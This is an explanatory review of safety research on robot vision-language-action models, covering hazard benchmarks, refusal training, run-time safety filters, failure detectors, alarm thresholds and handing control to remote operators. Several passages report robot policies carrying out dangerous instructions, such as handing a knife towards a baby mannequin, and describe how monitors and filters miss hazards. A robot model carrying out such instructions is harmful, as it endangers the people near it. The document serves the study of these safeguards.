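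*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether models act cautiously. It pairs tasks that need the same movement but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on the safe versions only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones, which they had not been trained on.

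The pattern held on a real arm running π0, with 100 attempts per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of their hazardous counterparts. On the baby handover, the rates were 89% for the safe version and 82% for the hazardous one.

In this experiment, fine-tuning gave the models a skill without any rule about when to use it. It did not remove earlier caution, because early in training the models completed almost none of either kind of task. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models have knowledge of the hazards but that it fails to affect their movement, since a separate vision-language model recognised many of the same hazards. That evidence is indirect, because the separate model was much larger than π0's backbone. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) examines the internal activity of VLAs and reaches a compatible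 conclusion, that a model may still carry out the task by default even when its internal activity registers the danger.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave dangerous instructions to six general language models that controlled a robot directly. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object, while the other two did not. These models had extensive safety training and no robot fine-tuning, so comparing them with fine-tuned robot models can't show whether the safety training or the lack of fine-tuning explains the refusals.

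Training on examples of refusal can restore the behavior. Chen and colleagues mixed the safe demonstrations with an equal number of generated runs in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches, and returns to its resting position before doing harm. Hazardous completions on the real arm fell from 198 in 500 attempts to 2, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (47.4%). The refusal examples came from the same scenario templates as the tests, so the result is weaker evidence about hazards the templates don't cover. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in scenarios where the safe and unsafe instructions looked most alike, including the baby handover.

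When a customer later fine-tunes the model on ordinary demonstrations, the training objective again has no safety term. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unlabelled data removed control over grasp height, and it could plausibly remove a learned refusal too. Developers should therefore keep the refusal examples in every later training mixture and repeat the hazard tests afterwards.

### Not starting, and stopping halfway

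Robot demonstrations nearly always show a robot doing something. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave six policies in simulation an empty instruction, and all six started moving in every run. Five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the prompt stopped none of them.

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned one model with 15% of its instructions replaced by blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, to which the correct response was to stay still. The new policies no longer touched anything when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but only one of three training runs produced a policy that reliably kept the arm in place. All three policies still began acting on impossible requests.

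Stopping partway through a task is a further problem because the robot may be holding something. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task in simulation, then switched to a policy trained to suppress it. Several of the trained policies never began the task on their own but finished it when they took over midway. Others left it unfinished by dropping the bottle the robot was holding.

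Liu and colleagues pair every moment of the forbidden task's demonstrations with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is, and train on these examples alongside the permitted tasks. Completion of the forbidden task after a takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no drops recorded, and the robot's other skills declined only slightly in the two task groups with published figures. Without the hold-still examples, the policy still completed the forbidden task in nearly every run. They apply the method only where a scripted hold first passes a safety check, because holding still, though appropriate with a wine bottle in the gripper, would hurt someone whose finger was caught in it.

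### Filters that override the policy

A run-time safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. The simplest version passes the policy's action if the critic predicts that the robot can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise uses the action it predicts to be safest. The filter doesn't require retraining the policy, so it can stay in place while a customer fine-tunes the model. *VLSA* (2025) proposes a layer of this type for VLAs and argues that reinforcement learning alone leaves safety as a soft objective, with behaviour still dependent on a model's probabilities.

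Older filters needed exact positions and a physical model of the scene, which works for avoiding collisions but not spills. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply the reachability calculation inside a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how each possible action would change them. A classifier learns from examples which compressed states count as failures, and the filter learns from the world model's predictions which actions lead towards those states. They checked the filter on a simulated car, where a conventional calculation gives the right answer, and used it to keep a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag.

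The world model is also the weakest part of this filter. If its training data includes no tearing bags, it may predict that the bag will hold.

A safety filter needs a fallback for when it rejects every option. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), the filter compares the policy's action with the 12 that the policy rates most probable. If none of them passes, the robot takes the policy's original action, even if the filter has just rejected it. The monitor also reads costs and object identities from the simulator, and these aren't available in a real kitchen.

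A safety filter can also keep a robot from completing its task. On ShieldVLA's navigation test, a filter-based baseline had a slightly lower safety cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 against 1.44), but it succeeded without a violation in 24% of trials, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA.

For semantic hazards, the filter can be another vision-language model that watches the scene and freezes the arm. Chen and colleagues tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 73% of chemical ones, and none of the cases where the robot was about to throw away something valuable. It also wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. *LEASH* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for robots run by language-model agents, with a planner and three gates that apply the same safety policy. It also includes a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical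 tasks. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a supervising model that halts a humanoid when a person is near and restarts it once the area is clear. Other monitors raise an alarm and call a person instead of choosing a new action.

### Standards and law

External requirements mostly concern the physical machine. The current industrial-robot standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, covers hazards such as crushing and impact. ISO/TS 15066:2016 gives guidance on limiting force and pressure when a robot works beside people. ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, and Chen and colleagues used it to define their hazard categories. None of these standards includes a method for showing that a neural network will refuse to hand over a knife.

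Existing rules don't fit humanoids well, because the usual emergency response is to cut the power, which makes a humanoid fall over. ISO has opened a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could cover a learned filter, though it is debatable whether a network that stays frozen after training "evolves". The regulation also treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer. A modification, whether physical or digital, is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk. A factory that fine-tunes a robot's model on its own recordings may therefore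 take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

### What no method guarantees

None of these methods guarantees that a robot will stay within its safety limits. Tayal and Nambi prove that their safety calculation converges on the right answer when every situation can be listed in a table. The proof doesn't cover a network that learns from camera images, so for such networks they report safety only as a measured result. Measuring very rare harms takes far more runs than any of these studies made.

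Developers combine several safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its own to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different hazards. If one misses 10% of hazards and another misses 23%, together they miss 2.3% when their errors are independent, and 10% when the second misses every hazard that the first misses. A planner and a filter that use the same cameras and similar vision-language models are probably closer to the second case.

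The most dependable safeguard a manufacturer can add is a cap on motor force, set in the controller where fine-tuning cannot change it. The cap will protect a finger from a closing gripper whatever the policy has learned, but it will not prevent injuries from a knife, which can cut with very little force.

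## Steering the robot while it works

A force cap protects everyone in the same way, but preferences vary by person and occasion. Users can choose a style before a run begins by putting speed and quality labels in the prompt or setting target scores for named qualities. If the robot then picks up a knife by the handle and is about to offer the user the blade, the user needs to correct it during the run. Developers can allow this without retraining the policy that moves the arm. The methods range from coaching, which takes a person's attention from start to finish, to software that chooses among proposed movements and can work with nobody watching.

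### Talking the robot through a task

π0.7's prompt has a line for the current step, and a person can rewrite it at any time during a run. Ai and colleagues used this to coach the robot through three kitchen jobs for which they had collected no demonstrations: loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying fries out of one, and toasting a bagel. Steps such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato" got it through the air fryer job that it had failed to finish when Ai and colleagues gave only the overall instruction, and it did better still when generated pictures of each step's result accompanied the words.

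Exame presented 5% and 95% as the air fryer success rates without and with guidance, but Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, gives a different account in Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. An early experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task. Shi blamed the early failures on the team's prompt writing. Her account is probably right, since she worked on the model, and it makes the result look more fragile because the wording alone made the difference. A family with a new air fryer would have to find the right words without a research team. Shi did not say how many attempts the rates were based on.

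A company can work out the wording of its instructions once and reuse it. A coaching session produces a record of what the robot saw, the overall task, the instructions so far and the instruction that came next. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned π0.7 on these records to predict the next instruction. The resulting high-level policy wrote the steps while the ordinary π0.7 carried them out, and on five tasks the pair did roughly as well as the robot with a live coach. Nobody had to record new movements by remote control. If coaches always said "hold the bag by its edges", the high-level policy should learn to give that instruction too, but the tests measured progress on the task, not how the robot carried it out.

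Coaching fails when the instructions don't change how the robot moves. Physical Intelligence's earlier models did very poorly under coaching because they generally could not follow the commands. This matters to outside developers because many of them use π0.5. Even π0.7 sometimes needs more than words. Its training data showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse, and when Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical to success. A developer can easily check for this problem by giving opposite instructions in the same scene and seeing whether the arm moves differently.

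### Corrections that change what the robot attends to

A coach's instruction covers one step, but "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" also contains a reason, which should still apply tomorrow when the laptop has moved. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method from MIT and New York University that uses language models to extract that reason and store it.

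FLEX controls a robot that plans its path by maximising a reward, so it does not apply directly to a VLA. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a movement, such as how close it brings the cup to the laptop:

reward = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The user's words determine which features are on the list, and demonstrations set the weights θ. After each typed correction, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) edits the list in three steps:

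1. **Add.** The model decides whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one and writes the code that computes it.
2. **Generalise.** It infers the intent behind the correction and widens features to match, so "distance from the laptop" becomes "distance from electronic devices".
3. **Mask.** It goes through the features one at a time and removes those that don't matter for this task, such as the distance from a wooden bowl.

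The robot then re-estimates the weights and plans a new path. Its choice of path depends on which objects the feature covers. Suppose the reward subtracts the length of the path in metres and the number of seconds the cup spends above a laptop. The next day, a phone lies where the laptop was. The direct path is 0.6 metres long and spends one second above the phone, and a detour that avoids the phone is 0.9 metres long. The direct path scores −0.6 and the detour −0.9, so the robot carries the coffee over the phone. If the feature also counts time above phones, the direct path scores −1.6 and the robot takes the detour.

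The researchers first tested FLEX in a simulated grid world with seven scenarios, each needing a different combination of edits. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. When a language model rewrote the whole feature list in a single request, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, with the lowest in the simplest case, where the list lacked one feature. In the scenario that needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.83 for a method that only removes features and 0.69 for one that only adds them.

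The next test used a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. The arm received five corrections in a row, with new objects after each one. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed corrections in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both rival methods at understanding their intent, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers told participants which preference to convey, and participants watched the arm in simulation because some rival methods moved it erratically. The study is therefore decent evidence that FLEX can interpret ordinary people's corrections, but weak evidence that people would enjoy having the robot at home.

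FLEX also misses some corrections, such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", because they change the weight of a feature already on the list and FLEX uses language only to change the list. Its guesses about intent rely on common sense, so they can be wrong for people with unusual preferences. For example, someone with a waterproof phone may prefer the shorter path.

### Sketches and nudges

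A VLA has no list of features to edit. Its movements can still be pushed while the network is producing them, because flow matching shapes them over several rounds. *VG-Steer* (2026) describes the standard technique, which adds a correction in every round and leaves the network's weights alone:

steered direction = policy's direction − λ × ∇D

D measures how far the half-finished movement is from what the person wants, ∇D is the direction in which that distance grows fastest, and λ sets the strength of the push.

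In the cup and vase example, the demonstrations are split evenly between left and right. If the user sketches a path on the right, a small push in the first of five rounds is enough to steer the movement that way, because it is still mostly random numbers. The policy then fills in the rest as it learned to. By the last round, the movement may already run 10 cm to the left of the vase, and a push that shifted it 10 cm to the right would send the cup into the vase.

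Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, took D from three kinds of input: a click on the camera image, a sketched path, and a physical nudge of the arm. They caution that a naive intervention can take the robot into situations not covered in its training data, where it breaks constraints or fails the task. They compared six ways of combining the input with the policy's own sampling on simulated and real benchmarks. Stochastic sampling with a diffusion policy, a close relative of flow matching, gave the best trade-off between following the person's input and staying near the training data.

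Staying near the training data has a cost as well. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, point out that guidance of this kind can only favour movements the policy would already produce, and recovering from a mistake may need one it wouldn't. In their system the user draws a line on the camera image, marks a point, or gives a rough direction. A small separate model with 0.77 billion parameters, trained on 500 recordings of unstructured play with the same robot, turns this into a draft movement. The software mixes the draft with noise, and the main policy refines the mixture:

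starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × random noise

The robot carries out the draft unchanged at γ = 0, and the draft has no effect at γ = 1. Zou and colleagues raise γ with each new chunk. If it starts at 0.2 and grows by 0.2 each time, the draft has no effect by the fifth chunk. Even a few rounds of refinement can pull a movement far from its draft, so they also run the policy's refinement rounds backwards from the draft to find noise that would have produced it, and blend that with fresh noise. This makes the shift in control from the person to the policy smoother.

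The test used a real robot arm that put bread into a pot, the left slot of a toaster or the right slot. The training data used the same instruction for all three places, so a user could not choose one by wording the instruction differently. The table shows results averaged over the three places.

| Policy | Task progress without steering | Task progress with steering | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
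| π0.5 | 59.6% | 79.9% | 2.6 |
| Diffusion Policy | 46.5% | 64.7% | 4.2 |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.3% | 3.0 |

The arm moved in the indicated direction after at least 97% of interventions with every policy. Progress on the task was much lower, so a robot can move where someone points and still mishandle the bread. Six volunteers who had never used the system got a five-minute introduction and made five attempts each. They made about as much progress as experienced users but had to intervene more often, because the experienced users could anticipate failures.

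Steered runs can also become training data, as corrections can. After two or three rounds of retraining π0.5 on them, average success across three tasks rose by 15.5% and interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 per run. Zou and colleagues kept only runs that resembled expert demonstrations and weren't much longer, which worked better than choosing successful runs at random. Like other filters that favour speed, this one could discard careful runs.

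Steering strongly toward a sketch overrides some of what the policy learned about obstacles. If a user carelessly draws a line through a vase, the robot may follow it, so a safety filter should check the movement after steering. Showing the user the plan first also helps. The model in *Action-Sketcher* (2026) draws its intended movement on the camera image, and the user can move a point or redraw an arrow before the arm starts. In one example, the user changed a valid plan to suit a preference. The robot has to wait for these edits, but the user can correct its planned grip on a knife before it touches the knife.

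### Choosing among several proposed movements

Running a flow-matching policy several times on the same images gives several different movements. Software can score them and have the robot carry out the best one, without the user's help during the run. Methods differ mainly in how they score the movements. V-GPS uses a value function, RoboMonkey uses a verifier trained for the purpose, and FOREWARN uses a vision-language model that judges each movement's predicted outcome.

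How much this helps depends on how often the policy proposes what the person wants. If a share p of its proposals are good, then

chance that at least one of N proposals is good = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a robot holds the chip bag by its edges 30% of the time and squeezes it otherwise, five candidate grips include at least one edge grip 83% of the time. With 20 candidates, the figure is 99.9%. With a perfect judge, the robot would use the edge grip that often. Suppose instead that the judge recognises every edge grip but also approves one squeeze in ten, and the software picks at random among the approved candidates. With five candidates, the robot then uses the edge grip 73% of the time, and adding more candidates can't raise that above 81%. If only 1% of proposals are edge grips, the ceiling is 9%, because most of the grips the judge approves are squeezes.

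Taking the highest-scoring candidate is also risky because the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top score goes to one the judge overrates, such as a movement towards the wrong drawer. And if the policy never proposes an edge grip, sampling can't produce one. The software can then stop or ask for help, but it should not carry out the least bad grip the policy proposed.

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that genuine steering has to reach beyond the movements a policy would propose. That seems too strong for preferences about how the robot does a task. If the demonstrations include careful handovers, selecting those is enough, and safer than pushing the robot towards something new. The argument is stronger for recoveries, which demonstrations rarely contain. Choosing actions chunk by chunk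 can also mix styles, such as passing left of a vase in one chunk and right of it in the next. The paper also mentions a method that searches for actions that are consistent over time.

### The time available

When a robot runs at 50 Hz, software has less than a second to choose its next chunk of actions, because the robot switches to that chunk before the current one ends.

| Event | Time | Commands at 50 Hz |
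|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk | 1 second | 50 |
| Part carried out before switching | 0.3 or 0.5 seconds | 15 or 25 |
| One calculation, simplest version | 38 milliseconds | about 2 |
| One calculation with past frames and subgoal images | up to 127 milliseconds | about 6 |
| Longest delay simulated in training | 240 milliseconds | 12 |
| New subgoal images | 1.25 seconds | about 62 |

The robot keeps moving while it calculates, and it was trained to handle new actions arriving up to 240 milliseconds late. The slowest version of the model takes 127 milliseconds to calculate one candidate, which leaves 113 for a judge. Calculating five candidates one after another would take 635 milliseconds, longer than the half second before the next chunk of actions is due. The simplest version would take 190 milliseconds for five, leaving 50 for the judge. Calculating the candidates together on one processor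 shortens the wait but still takes extra computing.

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a way to avoid waiting for a slow judge. A vision-language model draws the intended path once, at the start of the run. A geometric check then compares five candidate action chunks with the path in less than a millisecond, and the robot keeps running at 15 commands a second. But because the path is drawn only at the start, it doesn't account for a person who steps closer during the run.

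A judge that must predict the result of each movement is limited further by the time prediction takes. If each prediction took as long as π0.7 takes to generate its subgoal images, it would arrive after the robot had finished the whole chunk. Such a judge could still choose a grasp or an approach, when the robot can pause, but it could not supervise every chunk. Human commands are slow too. If a person takes two seconds to notice a problem and say "slower", an arm moving at half a metre a second will have travelled a metre by then.

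### Handing an object to a person

A person taking an object from a robot notices when the object arrives, how the arm approaches, how firmly the gripper holds on, and which end the robot offers. Liu and colleagues, writing about humanoids, argue that people read intent into a robot's posture, gaze and approach, so a robot that glances at the recipient before it reaches out should be easier to predict. Neither user study above tested this. FLEX's participants watched a simulated arm, and the volunteers who steered the bread robot never took anything from it.

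The end of the knife that the robot offers is the easiest of these to steer, because the robot chooses it when it grasps the knife, several seconds before the person is involved. A user can say "give me the handle", correct a sketch of the planned grasp, or let a judge choose among grasps. These methods work only if the policy sometimes holds a knife by the blunt edge of its blade. There is less time to steer the approach, though a sketched path or a rule about distance from the face could shape it. A spoken correction may come too late if the arm is already close.

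A judge that sees only images might give a crushing grip and a gentle one the same rating. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) is part of newer work that adds touch to the signals used to steer the policy. This should help a robot pick up a bag of chips without crushing it.

None of these methods is fast enough for the moment of release. If the person tugs on the bag just after π0.7 has taken its latest images, and the robot carries out 25 steps per chunk, it won't take new images for half a second. The slowest version then needs another 127 milliseconds to respond, for a total of about 0.63 seconds. With 15 steps per chunk and the fastest version, the worst case is still 0.34 seconds. Someone who tugs at a bag and feels no response for half a second will probably pull harder, and the bag may tear. In *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, Jiang, Wang and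 colleagues identify the same slowness in methods that guide whole chunks, and develop guidance for a policy that produces its actions as a continuous stream. A manufacturer could also leave the release to a simple controller that reads force at the gripper many times between chunks.

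## Detecting trouble and handing control to a person

Steering helps only while someone, or some program, can still choose a good next movement. When a jar is slipping from the gripper or the robot has frozen in front of a drawer, a person may have to take command. A full handover of control has six steps:

1. Something raises an alarm. It may be a failure detector (a program that watches the run), a planner that can't tell which object the user meant, or a person who dislikes what they see.
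2. The robot stops, or moves somewhere it can wait safely, without dropping what it holds.
3. The person finds out what went wrong, ideally from a few seconds of video before the alarm.
4. Command passes to the person, and software cuts off the policy so that the two don't drive the arm at once.
5. Once the problem is fixed, the person gives command back.
6. The robot records both sides of the takeover and the reason for it.

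Most research covers the first step, and there is very little evidence about the fifth.

### Learning from failures, or from successes alone

*SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector that uses the VLA's internal activity. The researchers ran OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST on many tasks and marked each run as a success or a failure, without marking when a run went wrong. They then trained a small network to convert the VLA's last-layer activations, the numbers it computes just before producing a movement, into a failure score for each moment. In one simulated benchmark, the activations from failed runs of quite different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that one detector might work on tasks it was not trained on.

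SAFE can partly detect failures on tasks it wasn't trained on. In simulation, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time on unseen tasks, where guessing would give 50% and the best alternative gave 74%. On a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, no detector exceeded 64% on unseen tasks. The researchers suspect that the real failures were too varied to look alike inside the network.

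Collecting failures on purpose is slow and sometimes dangerous, and nobody can list them all in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, which trains on successes alone. It learns what the robot's observations normally look like and treats unfamiliar ones as a sign of trouble. The most reliable version trains a flow-matching network to turn normal observations into numbers that resemble random noise. The network turns unfamiliar observations into larger numbers than random noise would contain, and the size of those numbers is the failure score.

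FAIL-Detect reached about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Those figures use whichever score did best in each setting, which a developer couldn't know beforehand. The policies were also small and trained on single tasks. For a VLA, unfamiliarity is a weaker sign of failure, because people will ask it to do new things. SAFE tested the same score on unseen simulated tasks, where it separated failures from successes 71% of the time.

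*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) also needs no examples of failures, and it combines two signals. One measures how far the VLA's last-layer activations are from those it produced on its fine-tuning data. The other compares the unused end of each action chunk with the start of the next one. If the old chunk went left of a vase and the new one goes right, something may be wrong. The comparison divides the gap by how much the hand is moving, so a 2 cm disagreement counts for more when the robot is inserting a plug than when it is crossing the table.

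The action chunks revealed jerky, erratic motion, and the policy's activations revealed endless retrying. Neither signal works when the robot confidently stops early or carries out the wrong instruction, because nothing inside the policy looks unusual.

| Detector | Learns from | Reported result | Added time per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures | 78% separation on unseen simulated tasks, at most 64% on unseen real ones | Under 1 ms |
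| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Successes only | About 74% balanced accuracy on real robots, best score per setting | 33 to 40 ms |
| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data, plus successes to set the threshold | Precision-recall area of 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5 on six real tasks | 1 to 3 ms |

The results use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. Run length can also distort a detector's score. In the LIBERO simulator, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failures always last longest, and a detector that only tracked elapsed time would look perfect. SAFE avoids this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length.

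### How early the alarm comes

Many published examples show alarms that come too late to prevent the failure and can only help with cleanup. FAIL-Detect's score jumped as a part slipped out of the gripper, and in SAFE's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, aim to warn of failures before they happen. They argue that a detector trained on whole failed runs mostly learns what a failure looks like once it has happened, so they train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They used Gemini to find that point in the videos, at about one cent per failed run.

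A detector's score is the share of failures it catches at or before the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing would score about 20 out of 100 at best. On simulated tasks that needed a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39 and SAFE 30. On unseen real tasks they scored 25.8 and 25.1, barely better than guessing. Early warning on a real robot doing something new is therefore still largely unsolved, although training on the moments before a failure seems sound.

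Smoothing also delays warnings. Because a single change of plan is often harmless, VLA-FAIL smooths its chunk comparison, taking 90% of each score from the previous score and 10% from the newest comparison. If a policy that produces a new chunk twice a second suddenly began contradicting itself in every chunk, the smoothed score would take seven chunks, or 3.5 seconds, to get just over halfway to its new level.

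### Setting the alarm threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when it crosses a threshold, and most of these detectors set theirs by conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the developer records 99 successful runs that played no part in training and notes the highest failure score each one reached. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 numbers. The general rule, for n runs and a target α, is

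threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. Add one new successful run from the same conditions, and there are 100 runs, any of which is equally likely to hold any rank. The new run crosses the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, which happens 5% of the time. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration runs, since with fewer the rule asks for a score beyond the largest one recorded.

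The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer might have recorded. Two in three of those sets would give a rate between about 3% and 7%, and more than four in ten would give a rate above 5%.

The guarantee also applies only to successful runs. A detector that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% false-alarm target but catch only 5% of the failures.

The larger problem is that conditions in deployment may differ from those in the laboratory. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and a customer's kitchen is darker than the laboratory, which raises every score by one standard deviation. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. A shift of two standard deviations raises it to 64%. If a change lowers the scores instead, the detector gives few false alarms but misses more failures.

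Xu and colleagues saw the first kind of shift on real robots. They calibrated the detectors in the usual setting, then crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped a white or grey cleaning towel for a green one. With the original threshold, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating in the changed setting helped, but it requires a few dozen successful runs there.

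VLA-TuG's calibration replaces the average with a stricter requirement. The threshold must, with 90% confidence, keep false alarms below a set limit and catch at least a set share of failures in time. If the data can't support both, the method returns no threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this on 14 splits of simulated tasks into familiar and new ones. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the cases where the method gave a threshold, against at most 21% for ordinary conformal thresholds. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, presumably the hardest, while the ordinary methods always gave one. Some of the limits were also very loose, allowing up to 50% false alarms. Still, returning no threshold is useful, because the developer learns before delivery that the detector isn't good enough.

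Knowing both rates also lets an operator work out what an alarm means:

chance that an alarm is real = (f × c) / (f × c + (1 − f) × a)

If a detector catches 80% of a policy's failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of its successful runs, an alarm is real 77% of the time when the policy fails in 30% of runs, 47% when it fails in 10%, and 14% when it fails in 2%. As the policy improves, a smaller share of alarms are real and operators have more reason to ignore them, so the developer has to lower the false-alarm rate along with the failure rate.

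### Asking when the instruction is unclear

Sometimes the robot can do the job, but the request can be read in more than one way. KnowNo, a 2023 method from Allen Ren and colleagues, applied conformal prediction to this problem. A language model planner lists possible next steps with a probability for each, and the robot keeps every option above a cut-off calibrated on past instructions. The robot goes ahead if only one option remains and asks a person for help if there are several.

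Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone says "bring me the chips" in a kitchen with two bags. The planner gives the salted bag 0.5, the paprika bag 0.4 and a can of nuts 0.1. Both bags pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one. With a 5% error target, the options kept include the right one for 95% of instructions, provided the new instructions resemble the calibration ones. A household with its own names for things is a different site, so the same weakness applies as before.

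Later work by Bhatt and colleagues separates uncertainty about what the cameras show from uncertainty about what to do. This distinction is useful because a robot with a poor view can move its head before asking a person for help.

A VLA without a planner has no list of options. The nearest equivalent is to sample several movements and check whether they fall into separate groups. SAFE tested this with ten samples per step, and it separated failures from successes about 69% of the time on unseen simulated tasks. Drawing ten samples took π0 about 1.5 times as long as drawing one. Separate groups may be harmless. If half the movements pass left of the vase and half pass right, the robot should pick one, but if half go to one bag and half to the other, it should ask.

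### A robot caught holding something

A remote operator might need ten seconds to put on a headset and make sense of the scene, so the alarm has to stop the robot before it alerts the operator. Once the robot is waiting safely, a slow response only delays the task.

That depends on there being a safe way to wait. A robot holding a bag of chips can stand still, but one pouring coffee has to tip the pot upright first, and one holding a pan over a lit hob has to move the pan. These responses need to be chosen before the alarm, probably object by object. Manufacturers can make dangerous stops rarer by limiting what the robot picks up. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the home robot NEO, from the American company 1X, does not lift very heavy, hot or sharp things, so it should seldom have to stop while holding something dangerous,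 such as a knife.

The stop must also work without a network. Physical Intelligence reports that most of the outside robots it showed in October 2026 ran on models hosted in the cloud, and that some had connection trouble. A robot that runs one-second chunks and normally switches to the next chunk halfway through has half a second of movement left if a dropped connection keeps that chunk from arriving. After that, a program on the robot has to hold the arm in place.

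Alerts are also more useful when they tell the operator where to look, so VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a bad placement. On real tasks it had not seen before, its first guess was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type. Its top three guesses did better, and might at least distinguish failures the robot can retry from those that need a person immediately.

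### How many robots one person can watch

None of the studies above measured operator workload, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose each robot makes 20 attempts an hour and fails in 10% of them, and the detector catches 80% of failures and falsely flags 10% of successes. Each robot then raises 1.6 real alarms and 1.8 false ones an hour. If a takeover lasts three minutes and dismissing a false alarm takes one, each robot needs 6.6 minutes of an operator's attention an hour.

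Nine robots would take up the operator's whole hour. Five would take 33 minutes, but about 44% of alarms would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. The detector would also miss two failures an hour across the five, and the operator wouldn't be looking at those robots. Halving the false alarms would save 0.9 minutes per robot, while halving the failures would save 2.3, so a better policy would help the operator more than a better detector. No detector described here comes close to an 80% catch rate with 10% false alarms on unfamiliar real tasks.

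False alarms also do harm beyond the minutes they take up, because someone who has dismissed the last six alarms will probably spend less time checking the seventh.

### Remote operators at work

Companies already rely on remote or nearby operators, though mostly because the robots can't yet do the work. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says its factory robot AIR starts every job under a human operator's control and learns from the recordings. According to the company, the robot can typically work alone within a month, and the operator then stays on hand for anything it hasn't seen. The company's announcement gives no figure for how often the operator steps in after that.

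1X's NEO robot brings the arrangement into homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. CHIP.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that the first were due in American homes at the end of 2026. For chores NEO can't do, the owner books a session in Expert Mode. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes the expert as a 1X employee in the United States who wears a VR headset and looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner gives the expert access by voice or phone, and rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control.

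1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports. Even with a person controlling it throughout an early press trial, the company's robot, NEO, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

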